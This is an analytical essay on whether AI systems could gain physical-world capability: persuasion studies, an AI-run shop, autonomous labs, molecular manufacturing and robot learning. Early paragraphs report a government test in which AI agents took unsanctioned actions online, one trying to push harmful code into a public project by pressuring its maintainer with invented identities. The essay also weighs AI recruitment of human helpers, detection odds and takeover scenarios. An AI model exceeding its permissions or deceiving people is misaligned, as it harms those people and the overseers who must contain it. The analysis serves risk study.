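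Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems only tied with debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

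These results are only partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would barely beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI systems clearly beat trained humans, at least in text. But giving up pence from a bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests, and nobody had to break a rule or keep a secret. The participants had also signed up for a conversation. Outside a paid study, an AI system would first have to get strangers to answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks on messaging platforms could keep it from reaching them.

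In one well-documented case, AI agents tried to deceive strangers without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security exercise 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer, who decides what goes in, to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

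The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent understood that the people were real. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, but it does show that present systems can come up with the idea of manipulating a person as a step towards another goal. AISI adds that in several cases the agent failed because people were vigilant, and no technical barrier was in place to stop it. It sees the incident as part of a pattern with others that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported.

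A single refusal does little to stop an AI system that can ask other people. Suppose a system approaches 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing to help and a 1 in 100 chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.995^1000, or over 99 percent. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the fact that people talk to each other, but a system that recruits widely enough to be sure of finding a helper will very probably also be noticed. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone can trace the approach and stop the system. AISI contained its agents within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days before.

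### Directing people who are willing

People who have agreed to help, whether for wages or because they believe in the project, refuse less often, but their work needs managing. Luna has not managed its staff well. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

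*KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German retail news site etailment, reports that just over $60,000 of Luna's $100,000 was left after about five months. Revenue was around $20,000, and the AI model alone cost about as much. Rent, which News Anyway gives as $7,500 a month, would have come to $37,500. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs runs under another agent. That agent noticed that pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering all fresh food, so customers walked out.

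Two small businesses are limited evidence. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If that is right, its losses are partly advertising spending. The type of failure is more informative than the size of the loss. The painters painted and the staff served customers, even if late. The failures were in memory, pricing and judgement, which AI developers have been improving quickly. Luna is therefore weak evidence that physical limits will hold for a long time, because a better model could fix most of its mistakes without any change in the physical world.

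Harder physical work would need more from both the AI system and the person it works through. A shop assistant can manage on brief messages, but a technician repairing a pump might notice a smell or vibration that no camera picks up, and would have to know to mention it.

### Ordering parts and running machines

A contract manufacturer makes goods to a customer's design, so the customer needs no factory of its own. In principle this is the most powerful channel short of owning machines, because the manufacturer already has the equipment and skilled staff. The customer sends a file, a payment and a delivery address, as with the steel bracket. Laboratories that run experiments for paying customers work in a similar way. There is little public evidence of AI systems doing this on their own. The nearest examples are Luna's furniture and the branded merchandise on its shelves, neither of which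 is difficult to make.

The customer pays for setting up the machines as well as for the parts, so a single prototype can be expensive, and every design change means another order and another wait. A manufacturer may also run a credit check, ask for a licence or phone to ask what an odd part is for. These checks are less likely to reveal a harmful project when each order looks harmless on its own. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* raises this problem for sites like RentAHuman, where a filter would have to judge tasks in combination. Even if the suppliers filled every order, someone would still have to assemble the parts, and parts from several workshops rarely fit the first time.

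An AI system with the right access can operate many networked machines at once, at any hour, without having to pay or persuade anyone. But a machine can do only what its builders designed it to do. Luna watches its shop through security cameras, which cannot fill shelves or unpack deliveries. One morning in July, an employee wrote to say they would be half an hour late. Luna answered "no stress, get here safe", and the shop stayed shut until the employee arrived and opened it 91 minutes late.

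If the machines belong to someone else, the AI system also has to gain access and keep it. Owners can disconnect equipment that behaves strangely, and much of it needs a person nearby to load it, clean it or clear a jam. All four of the behaviours that AISI considers most significant involved code, messages or online accounts, and none involved physical equipment. There is therefore good evidence from 2026 that agents will try to misuse other people's computers, but hardly any on whether they could run a warehouse after taking control of its machines. More equipment will be reachable through this channel as companies connect robots and vehicles to networks, whatever happens to the other four channels.

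### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar reach their tenfold estimate by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from additional workers, then rounding 12 down to 10. The Forethought note gives some evidence for the first two factors, but all three have problems.

For better workers, Davidson and Hadshar cite American labourers' wages, which range from $13 to $26 an hour, and studies which found that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wage range is weak support because it compares the top with the bottom, and $26 is only a third more than the midpoint of $19.50. Wages also depend on where people live and how long they have been in the job. The studies of output within firms are better evidence, but using a factor of 2 means taking the top of their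 range and assuming that advice can bring every worker up to it. Some of the difference between workers must come from strength, dexterity and effort, and on an assembly line the speed of the belt limits even the best worker. But an AI directing the work might find methods that no worker uses today, so 2 is not a strict maximum.

The factor of 3 for organisations comes from the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Some of those firms do well because they hire better workers, whom Davidson and Hadshar have already counted. Others have a better location or a brand that lets them charge more, which good planning cannot give to every firm. Still, an able AI system would have most to offer in organisation. It could schedule work, chase late deliveries and spread a good method to a thousand factories in a day. Luna and its counterpart in Stockholm are far below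 the level of a top firm, so this factor assumes that future systems will be much better.

Davidson and Hadshar offer the least support for the last factor, writing only that office workers moving into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X." Doubling the manual workforce would require as many people willing and able to move as there are manual workers now. That may be possible in a rich country with many office workers, but it is impossible where most people already farm, build or carry things. Many office workers would also be older, or slow at first, and some would refuse to move.

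More and better workers also need capital to work with, and the formula for labour and capital given earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose better organisation multiplies the output of everything, the other two factors add labour, and labour has a weight of 0.6. In the cautious row, the three factors are instead 1.5, 2 and 1.5.

| Factors | Machines grow in step with labour | Machines fixed, ρ = 0 | Machines fixed, ρ = −1 |
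|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 12 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.5, 2 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Assuming that machine capacity stays fixed is pessimistic, since many factories sit idle at night and could run a second shift. But it is just as optimistic, at least for the first few years, to assume that capacity keeps pace with a fourfold rise in effective labour. A three- to sevenfold gain seems easier to defend than a tenfold one, and even a threefold gain could pay for a great many robots.

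### One job and a whole industry

A single job is simple to arrange. Luna's painters needed only an address, a colour and a payment, and if they had said no, Luna could have rung another firm. An industry needs thousands of jobs done in the right order every day, some of which only one supplier can do. If a product depends on 200 deliveries and each has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time, there is only a 13 percent chance that all of them will. Companies cope by keeping stocks and spare suppliers and by employing people to chase late deliveries. An AI system could probably do the chasing better, but it would still have to pay for the stocks.

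A gift, a theft or a lucky trade can pay for one job, but an industry has to bring in enough each month to cover wages, rent and materials. The shop in San Francisco has not managed this, even with a human company behind it. Persuasion also wears off, so an AI system that relied on it would have to keep persuading people. And people who would run one errand for a stranger have far more chances to ask what the work is for if it goes on for years. How much power that gives them depends on how many people the AI systems need and how easily the systems could replace them.

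Karnofsky's safe base, which might pass for a small trading firm, lies between these two cases. Evidence from 2026 makes it quite plausible that an AI system could run such a firm openly, since people will take orders and pay from an AI system when a legal employer backs it. Nobody has shown that an AI system could set up such a firm in secret, find its own directors and keep them.

Several feasible studies would provide better evidence. RentAHuman could publish how many physical jobs agents have paid for, excluding cancelled listings and stunts. Andon Labs, or a group with less to gain from publicity, could have AI agents run 50 small firms for two years, forbid staff to rescue them, and count how many firms survive. Persuasion researchers could repeat the donation experiment with requests that require a sacrifice or commitment, such as doing a day's work or signing a lease, and record how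 many participants report the request to someone else. To test the tenfold estimate, a manufacturer with several similar plants could have AI direct the workers in half of them, chosen at random, without changing the machines. If output in those plants rose by a fifth, AI-directed labour would pay for few robots. If output doubled within a year, reliance on human labour would limit AI systems much less than Lee expects, long before robots were ready to replace workers.

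## How far reasoning can replace experiment

An AI system could have money, willing workers and a fully equipped workshop and still not know what to tell the workers to do. Reasoning can supply some of the missing knowledge, as it did with CRISPR. The rest depends on measurements that nobody has made, and would be missing even if labour and machines cost nothing.

A good reasoner sometimes needs only a few measurements. Suppose an engineer has a million equally likely explanations for a fault, and each test has two possible outcomes. A test that splits the explanations evenly rules out half of them, so 20 such tests are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Someone who chooses tests badly might need thousands. But even a perfect reasoner needs about 20, unless earlier data have already made some explanations less likely than others. So Yudkowsky and Soares can be right that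 a better reasoner would learn far more from each experiment, and Amodei can be right that cleverer physicists would still lack data. The number of experiments still needed depends on the question and on why calculation alone cannot answer it.

### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball as an example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by 5^12, or about 244 million times, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. In general, if the first error is δ and prediction becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the time available is

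T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. Ganguly (2025) states formally that if λ is positive, an observer with finite precision can predict the system only for a finite time. Because that time grows with the logarithm of precision, measuring the ball five times more precisely lets us predict only one more bounce. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits prediction however intelligent the predictor is, since every instrument has limited precision and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty in any starting position.

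The limit of prediction is harder to establish for a real system. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that researchers reproduced past weather with some skill for at least 33 days by adjusting a weather model's starting conditions. To make these adjustments, they used records of how the weather turned out, which a forecaster does not have. The adjusted conditions also helped less in a second model, so part of the gain probably came from offsetting the first model's errors. The result suggests that the limit is longer than two weeks, but nobody yet has the measurements to forecast a month ahead.

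*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument would also rule out successful human planning, yet people live among the same chaotic systems and still make plans that work. Control can also replace prediction. For example, vibrating a double pendulum fast enough holds it upright. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events, much as a good pinball player traps the ball with a flipper and takes aim.

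These replies seem right for most engineering, because engineers design factories so that small errors die out. Chaos matters more when nobody can control the system. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it hard to control one particular person precisely for years. But an AI system that needs help from any one of thousands of people would not need such precision.

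### The cost of exact chemistry

Physicists know the equations that govern chemistry, so in principle an AI system could calculate how a new material will behave without making it. The trouble is the size of the calculation. The most complete method considers every way in which a molecule's electrons can occupy the available orbitals, the states that electrons can be in. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, discuss a calculation of this kind for propane, a common fuel gas, in a simplified form with 26 electrons and 23 orbitals. There are 13 electrons of each spin, and an orbital can hold one of each, so the number of arrangements is

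C(23,13)² ≈ 1.3 × 10^12

where C(23,13) is the number of ways to choose 13 orbitals out of 23. Doubling both the electrons and the orbitals raises the count to about 3 × 10^25, more than 20 trillion times as many. *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2025) reports what was then the largest calculation of this type, with over 10^15 arrangements. It kept 1,500 nodes of a computing cluster busy for up to 8.6 hours, and its subject was one atom of magnesium.

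But chemists rarely need an exact answer. Loos and colleagues show that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements contribute much to the energy, and that a method which looks for those comes extremely close to the exact energy with far less computation. Rougher methods can handle much larger structures. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a blog post about proposed microscopic machines, the computational physicist titotal (2023) writes that even these approximations do not scale particularly well, and that a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A commenter replies that a few weeks is not long for a patient AI system, and that almost unlimited AI labour might find better approximations.

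Better approximations would replace some experiments, but a chemist who applies one to an unfamiliar material still has to check whether it is accurate enough, usually by making the material and measuring it.

### Facts on record and facts that nobody wrote down

A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Many proteins contain thousands of atoms, too many for exact calculation. But in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It could skip most of the physics because it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling with laboratory results since 1971.

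This case supports both sides. It shows that an AI system can find patterns that people had missed in existing data, and archives in other fields may contain more of these patterns. But in fields without such an archive, like robotics, researchers first have to collect the data.

Other facts are not recorded anywhere. Titotal gives the example of a laboratory colleague who has been accidentally contaminating samples. No one could deduce this from chemical theory, so someone has to notice it. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* makes a similar point about intelligence work, where information on North Korea remains hard to collect however well analysts process what they have. A single observation can fill such a gap, but someone first has to suspect that the missing fact matters and get close enough to look.

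### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Even if some experiments are unavoidable, an AI system can try to make them cheaper and faster. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The software keeps a model of what has been learned so far, picks the next experiments, and translates them into instructions for the machines. The machines mix, heat and measure, and the software uses the results to update the model before the next round. *Materials Informatics* (2026) gives the example of a reactor that drives chemical reactions with light, analyses the product with a spectrometer and sends the reading to a controller that sets up the next reaction.

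One of the best-documented recent results comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA with a lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and many chemicals whose effects depend on one another.

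GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures for plates with 384 tiny wells, and a checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Machines then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next batch. Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The cheapest recipe produced protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and gave 27 percent more protein per litre.

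The comparison flatters GPT-5 somewhat. The $698 comes from another group's published figures, not from a test on the same equipment. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA and improved the lysate, and the researchers gave GPT-5 web access and the rival group's paper. Performance jumped in the next round, and nobody can say how much each change contributed. The standard mixture also used less lysate and DNA than the rival recipe, and those two ingredients made up over 90 percent of the rival's cost. On the published figures, using less of them would by itself have brought the cost to about $560 a gram if the yield had held up, which is half of the whole saving. (GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that kept the yield high with less of the expensive ingredients.)

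People also did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol for the machines, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and tested awkward liquids by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that human oversight is needed and that the result covers only one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, six appeared clearly in a standard test. Ginkgo said at the announcement that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

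GPT-5 made serious mistakes on only two of 480 plates. On one, a unit conversion error filled every well with only two sugars. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a wrong command in a laboratory can do more harm than a wrong sentence, because it can waste scarce material or damage equipment. Here the checking program had already filtered out many unworkable designs.

According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's Jason Kelly credits the gain to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across a hundred parallel hypotheses, not to the system being smarter than scientists. The system tested nearly 30,000 mixtures, which fits his explanation. The project is therefore much stronger evidence that AI can run more experiments in parallel than that it needs fewer of them. A fairer test of reasoning would give an older statistical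 program the same robots and the same number of plates, then compare the recipes.

The schedule gives more support to people who expect rapid progress. With enough equipment, the chemistry could have been done in six rounds of 20 hours, or five days of the six months. Preparation, repairs to the method and waiting for machines probably took up much of the rest, and better organisation could shorten all of these. But this reaction is unusually quick. A laboratory that tests whether a drug works in ageing mice, or whether a coating lasts ten winters, can shorten a much smaller share of its schedule.

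The best-known autonomous laboratory in materials science is A-Lab, which makes inorganic compounds from powders. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) gives a 71 percent success rate for this kind of autonomous synthesis, the figure A-Lab's developers published in 2023. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists later argued that the software had misinterpreted many of the X-ray measurements and that A-Lab had made no new materials. Their criticism matters for autonomous laboratories in general, because a faster cycle helps only if the software correctly identifies what the laboratory has made. *AI4X Roadmap* says these laboratories can cut an experimental cycle from months to days, but that turning a laboratory discovery into a commercial product typically takes 10 to 20 years.

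### A trial with beginners

When no robot can do an experiment, an AI system has to rely on people, and its advice may not make up for their lack of practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, and without being taught the methods, participants tried to complete a set of biology tasks that have medical uses and could also help someone make a weapon.

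Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the difference means very little. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success by about a quarter, to 2.62. The group with AI tended to get further through the steps, and on one of the easier tasks 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent without AI.

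So few people completed the sequence that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have detected this only about 36 percent of the time. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent of people to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, overestimating both the beginners and the AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn a physical technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

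These results set a baseline for mid-2025 and are good evidence that high scores on written biology tests did not translate into similar success in the laboratory. They do not set a limit for later models. Some failures came from wrong answers in a design step done entirely on a computer, where AI has been improving quickly. Lack of manual skill may be slower to overcome, though a system that watched through a camera and corrected each movement might help more than one that answers typed questions. Trained people could also get more out of the same model, because they can recognise a bad answer. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

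### Drexler's case for molecular manufacturing

All these limits apply to an AI system that has to work with ordinary laboratories and factories. The most ambitious proposal for escaping them is molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won the Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon.

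In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler proposes using tiny machines instead to hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen places. The machines would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules away from everything else. Small devices would join molecules into parts, and larger ones would join the parts into products, including more factories. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, imagined a machine that might fit on a desk and turn simple fuels such as natural gas into diamond-like products.

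The expected gain comes from making machines smaller. An arm a millionth as long moves a millionth as far with each stroke, so at the same speed it completes a million times as many strokes per second. Drexler concludes that output per kilogram of machinery would rise by the same factor. If that is even roughly right, the first working factory would soon make many of the limits on ordinary industry irrelevant.

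Yudkowsky uses this possibility to explain how an AI system with no industry of its own could defeat everyone. In an early version, which a commenter quotes under titotal's post, a superintelligence learns to predict protein structures, orders proteins from commercial laboratories, and uses them to build tiny tools that make better ones. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures. In a later version, quoted in *Grey goo is unlikely*, the end products are "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Yudkowsky presents the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a real one might find something better.

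Bacteria are the best evidence that tiny self-copying machines are possible. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* points out that they take their surroundings apart molecule by molecule, and that 20 doublings turn one into more than a million. But bacteria have soft parts, work in water, and evolved through billions of years of trial and error. They therefore do not show that anyone can build a dry, rigid version, or that a designer could get one right after a few attempts.

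### The chemistry that nobody has demonstrated

Smalley thought the rigid version was impossible. He had earlier argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own molecular machines, work without them. Smalley accepted the comparison but said that enzymes need water, and that nothing that depends on water can make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. He also argued that without something like an enzyme to guide them, two molecules pushed together will react, but usually in the wrong way. He suspected that the reactions that work reliably under mechanical control form "a very, very short list".

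The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, treated Smalley's remarks on enzymes as a concession that precise assembly is possible. Smalley conceded this only for assembly in water, which Drexler's factories would not use. Drexler's better answer is that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond from vapour, without enzymes. He added that a designer can choose reactions that work and avoid the rest, but this assumes that enough of them work, which Smalley doubted.

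In the year after the exchange, the magazine The New Atlantis wrote that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version. Nobody had demonstrated it either. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to reach large-scale controlled assembly by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030, but titotal found that its publications were all theoretical. One of them simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to pull away to release the pair, which can tear the atoms off the surface again. In the first simulations, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed that it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe, though a commenter suggests a physical reason why it might.

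The only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months and moved to silicon, where it built a tiny mechanical switch. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface, so experimenters could not see whether a placement had worked. Theory had not revealed this obstacle, and the work on designing the best tool was of no practical use until someone could see the result.

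Titotal guesses that molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. An advanced AI system would speed this up, but titotal doubts the speedup would be spectacular, because people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. A highly automated laboratory could remove much of that delay once someone had built it. The 60-year figure is a personal guess by someone who works in a related field, so it deserves little weight. The list of tasks that have to come first is more useful.

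Some readers objected that titotal had examined only one route and that a superintelligence would look for others. One suggested combining living cells with materials that only industry can make now, and another thought heavily engineered bacteria would be dangerous enough. These routes look more promising to me than diamond does, and titotal also finds DNA-based machines the most interesting field. But relying on them weakens part of Yudkowsky's argument, because the diamond scenario seemed to show that physics allows a fast, decisive route. If the claim is only that some route must exist, we can't tell from it how many experiments the route would take, or therefore whether people would have time to notice.

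### Results that would change minds

Smalley asked for a working chemistry, and Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. An experiment would persuade more people than a review. The most persuasive experiment would be to build a chosen three-dimensional structure from perhaps a thousand controlled placements, in any stiff material. Each placement would have to be very reliable, because if one in 1,000 failed, only about 37 percent of such structures would be perfect. Drexler's designs allow for some faulty parts, but nobody has come close to even this standard. A machine that made a working copy of one of its own parts would persuade sceptics even more.

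Evidence against Drexler is harder to get, because he can always answer a failure by proposing other molecules. A well-funded group with good imaging and a current AI system could test several hundred candidate reactions in a vacuum and publish how many worked reliably. If the number stayed tiny across many materials, Smalley's short list would look right.

Neither result would settle Yudkowsky's claim about speed. To test it, researchers could give an AI system only published data, have it design small molecular machines, and record its predictions before a laboratory builds anything. If the share of designs that worked at the first attempt rose steeply from one generation of models to the next, reasoning would be replacing experiment in the field that matters most to his argument. If each design still needed dozens of rounds of testing, an AI system trying to take this route would need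 a laboratory, materials and a long time without interruption.

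## Whether robots can do the manual work

An AI system that has worked out what to build still needs people or robots to build it. Robots have welded and painted cars for decades, but most of them repeat a fixed sequence of movements in a space that engineers arranged around them. The manual work left to people tends to vary. A part may lie at a different angle each time, a cable may sag, or a bolt may have rusted. In their debate, Cotra thought that control software limited robots more than hardware did, while Lee also doubted that the motors and hands were good enough. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Cotra for light work in tidy places, and Lee for work that depends on touch, force or long service without repair.

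### How a robot learns to move

The usual way to teach a robot manual tasks starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The model learns to predict the operator's next movement from the camera images and the positions of the joints. Engineers call this imitation learning and the trained controller a policy. Imitation learning suits tasks that nobody can write down as rules, such as straightening a crumpled towel. But a small error can put the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated, and its next movement is then likely to be worse.

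In reinforcement learning, the robot tries movements, receives a score and adjusts its policy to score higher. This can take a huge number of attempts, so engineers usually run them in a simulator, where falls do no damage. Simulation works well for walking and flying but much less well for handling objects, because grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and the exact points of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

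A robot also has to react quickly, and large AI models are slow, so engineers stack controllers that run at different speeds. The two-armed household robot in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) is a typical case. Its learned policy makes a new plan ten times a second, and each plan covers the next 50 steps. The robot issues joint commands 30 times a second, and a conventional controller adjusts the movement 1,000 times a second. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which engineers make by taking a model trained on internet text and images and teaching it to output movements. The policy therefore starts with some information about objects such as mugs before anyone shows the robot how to lift them. A general AI model may run above the policy to keep track of a long job. According to *Where Autonomy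 Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the humanoid robot maker Figure uses OpenAI's models in this way.

### A shortage of recorded movement

People have recorded far less movement than text, and Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, puts a number on the difference. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large model, he estimates, and the largest set of teleoperated robot data reported by August 2025 came to about one year. If those years run round the clock, the comparison is between

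100,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 876 million hours

and 8,760 hours. At one year of data per year, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

Data collection has become much faster since then. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the start-up Generalist AI reported more than 270,000 hours in 2025. By April 2026 the company claimed over half a million, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Half a million hours is 57 years, which cuts Goldberg's ratio from 100,000 to about 1,750. The two announcements were five months apart, and if the total kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 876 million hours in about five years. At $20 an hour, the wages would come to about $17.5 billion, which a very large company could afford. But two figures from one company are weak evidence of a trend. Much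 of Generalist's data also doesn't show a robot moving, because it comes from pincers that people wear while they work.

No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models did. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg thought researchers could not extract precise finger movements from such footage in the foreseeable future. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoScale* that imprecise estimates of these movements were already useful. They trained a model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from cameras on people's heads, using software to estimate hand positions. They then trained it on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at a table. After that, with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded a shirt with 88 percent success and unscrewed bottle caps with 55 percent. Models that skipped either of the earlier training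 stages failed.

Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data in four years, but only from machines that handle packages. He recommends combining learned policies with older engineering methods so that robots can start doing paid work, record data as they go, and then expand to similar tasks. Ambi's business model is the same, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sensible enough on its own.

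### What more data buys

Spending billions of dollars on recordings makes sense only if robots improve predictably as the data grow. *Physical AI* cites an analysis of 327 papers, which found that performance generally follows a power law in data, model size and computing, meaning that each doubling brings a similar proportional improvement. Zheng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence from real robots. They trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video and measured L, the error in predicting hand movements in videos the models had not seen. It followed

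L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

almost exactly. (They describe D as hours, but the formula gives sensible values only if D is in thousands of hours.) Over the same range, the robot's average score on five tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. The score gives credit for partial success, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71 percent of its attempts. The straight line can't continue forever either, since the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

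In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, success at folding clothes rose from 34 percent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 percent with 120 hours, but was 82 percent with 160. The remaining failures began when the robot got itself into positions that the demonstrators had never been in. More good demonstrations would not have helped, so people had to step in and record corrections. *IronMind* (2026) reports that error kept falling up to 10,000 hours of training data, but it measured much of the improvement by comparing predicted movements with recorded ones, without running a robot. *Physical AI* concludes that researchers have not yet established a reliable link between this kind of error and success at a task, although Zheng and colleagues found a close link in one system.

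*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that the curves mostly cover training before a robot is deployed, or extra computing during a single attempt. They don't describe a robot that keeps learning at work. If a robot turned each new job into a lasting skill, it might need far fewer demonstrations for the next one.

Precision may be the most expensive thing to learn from examples. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained over 100 policies in simulation, many of them to put a square peg in a square hole. For a given clearance between peg and hole, the failure rate F fell with the number of demonstrations N as

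F = B / N^k

where B and k are constants. Cutting failures to a tenth therefore takes 10^(1/k) times as many demonstrations. With 10 millimetres of clearance, k was 0.72, so going from 90 to 99 percent success would take about 25 times the data. At 5 millimetres it would take about 720 times, and at 4 millimetres over 180,000 times. Xu and colleagues estimate that this system could never get below 2.35 millimetres, however many demonstrations it had, while many factory parts fit to within a small fraction of a millimetre.

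However, the limit depended on the whole system, and other changes moved it. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the robot's wrist and fell to 1.27 with cleaner demonstrations. The cleaner demonstrations came from an aggressive scripted controller that succeeded only about half the time, with its failures discarded. A cautious controller nearly always succeeded, but its small corrections made its demonstrations harder to learn from. None of this work used a physical robot. Factories can also use conventional control, an older method that reaches high precision using a mathematical model of the arm and the part, without demonstrations. A learned policy could bring the peg close to the hole, and conventional control could then insert it.

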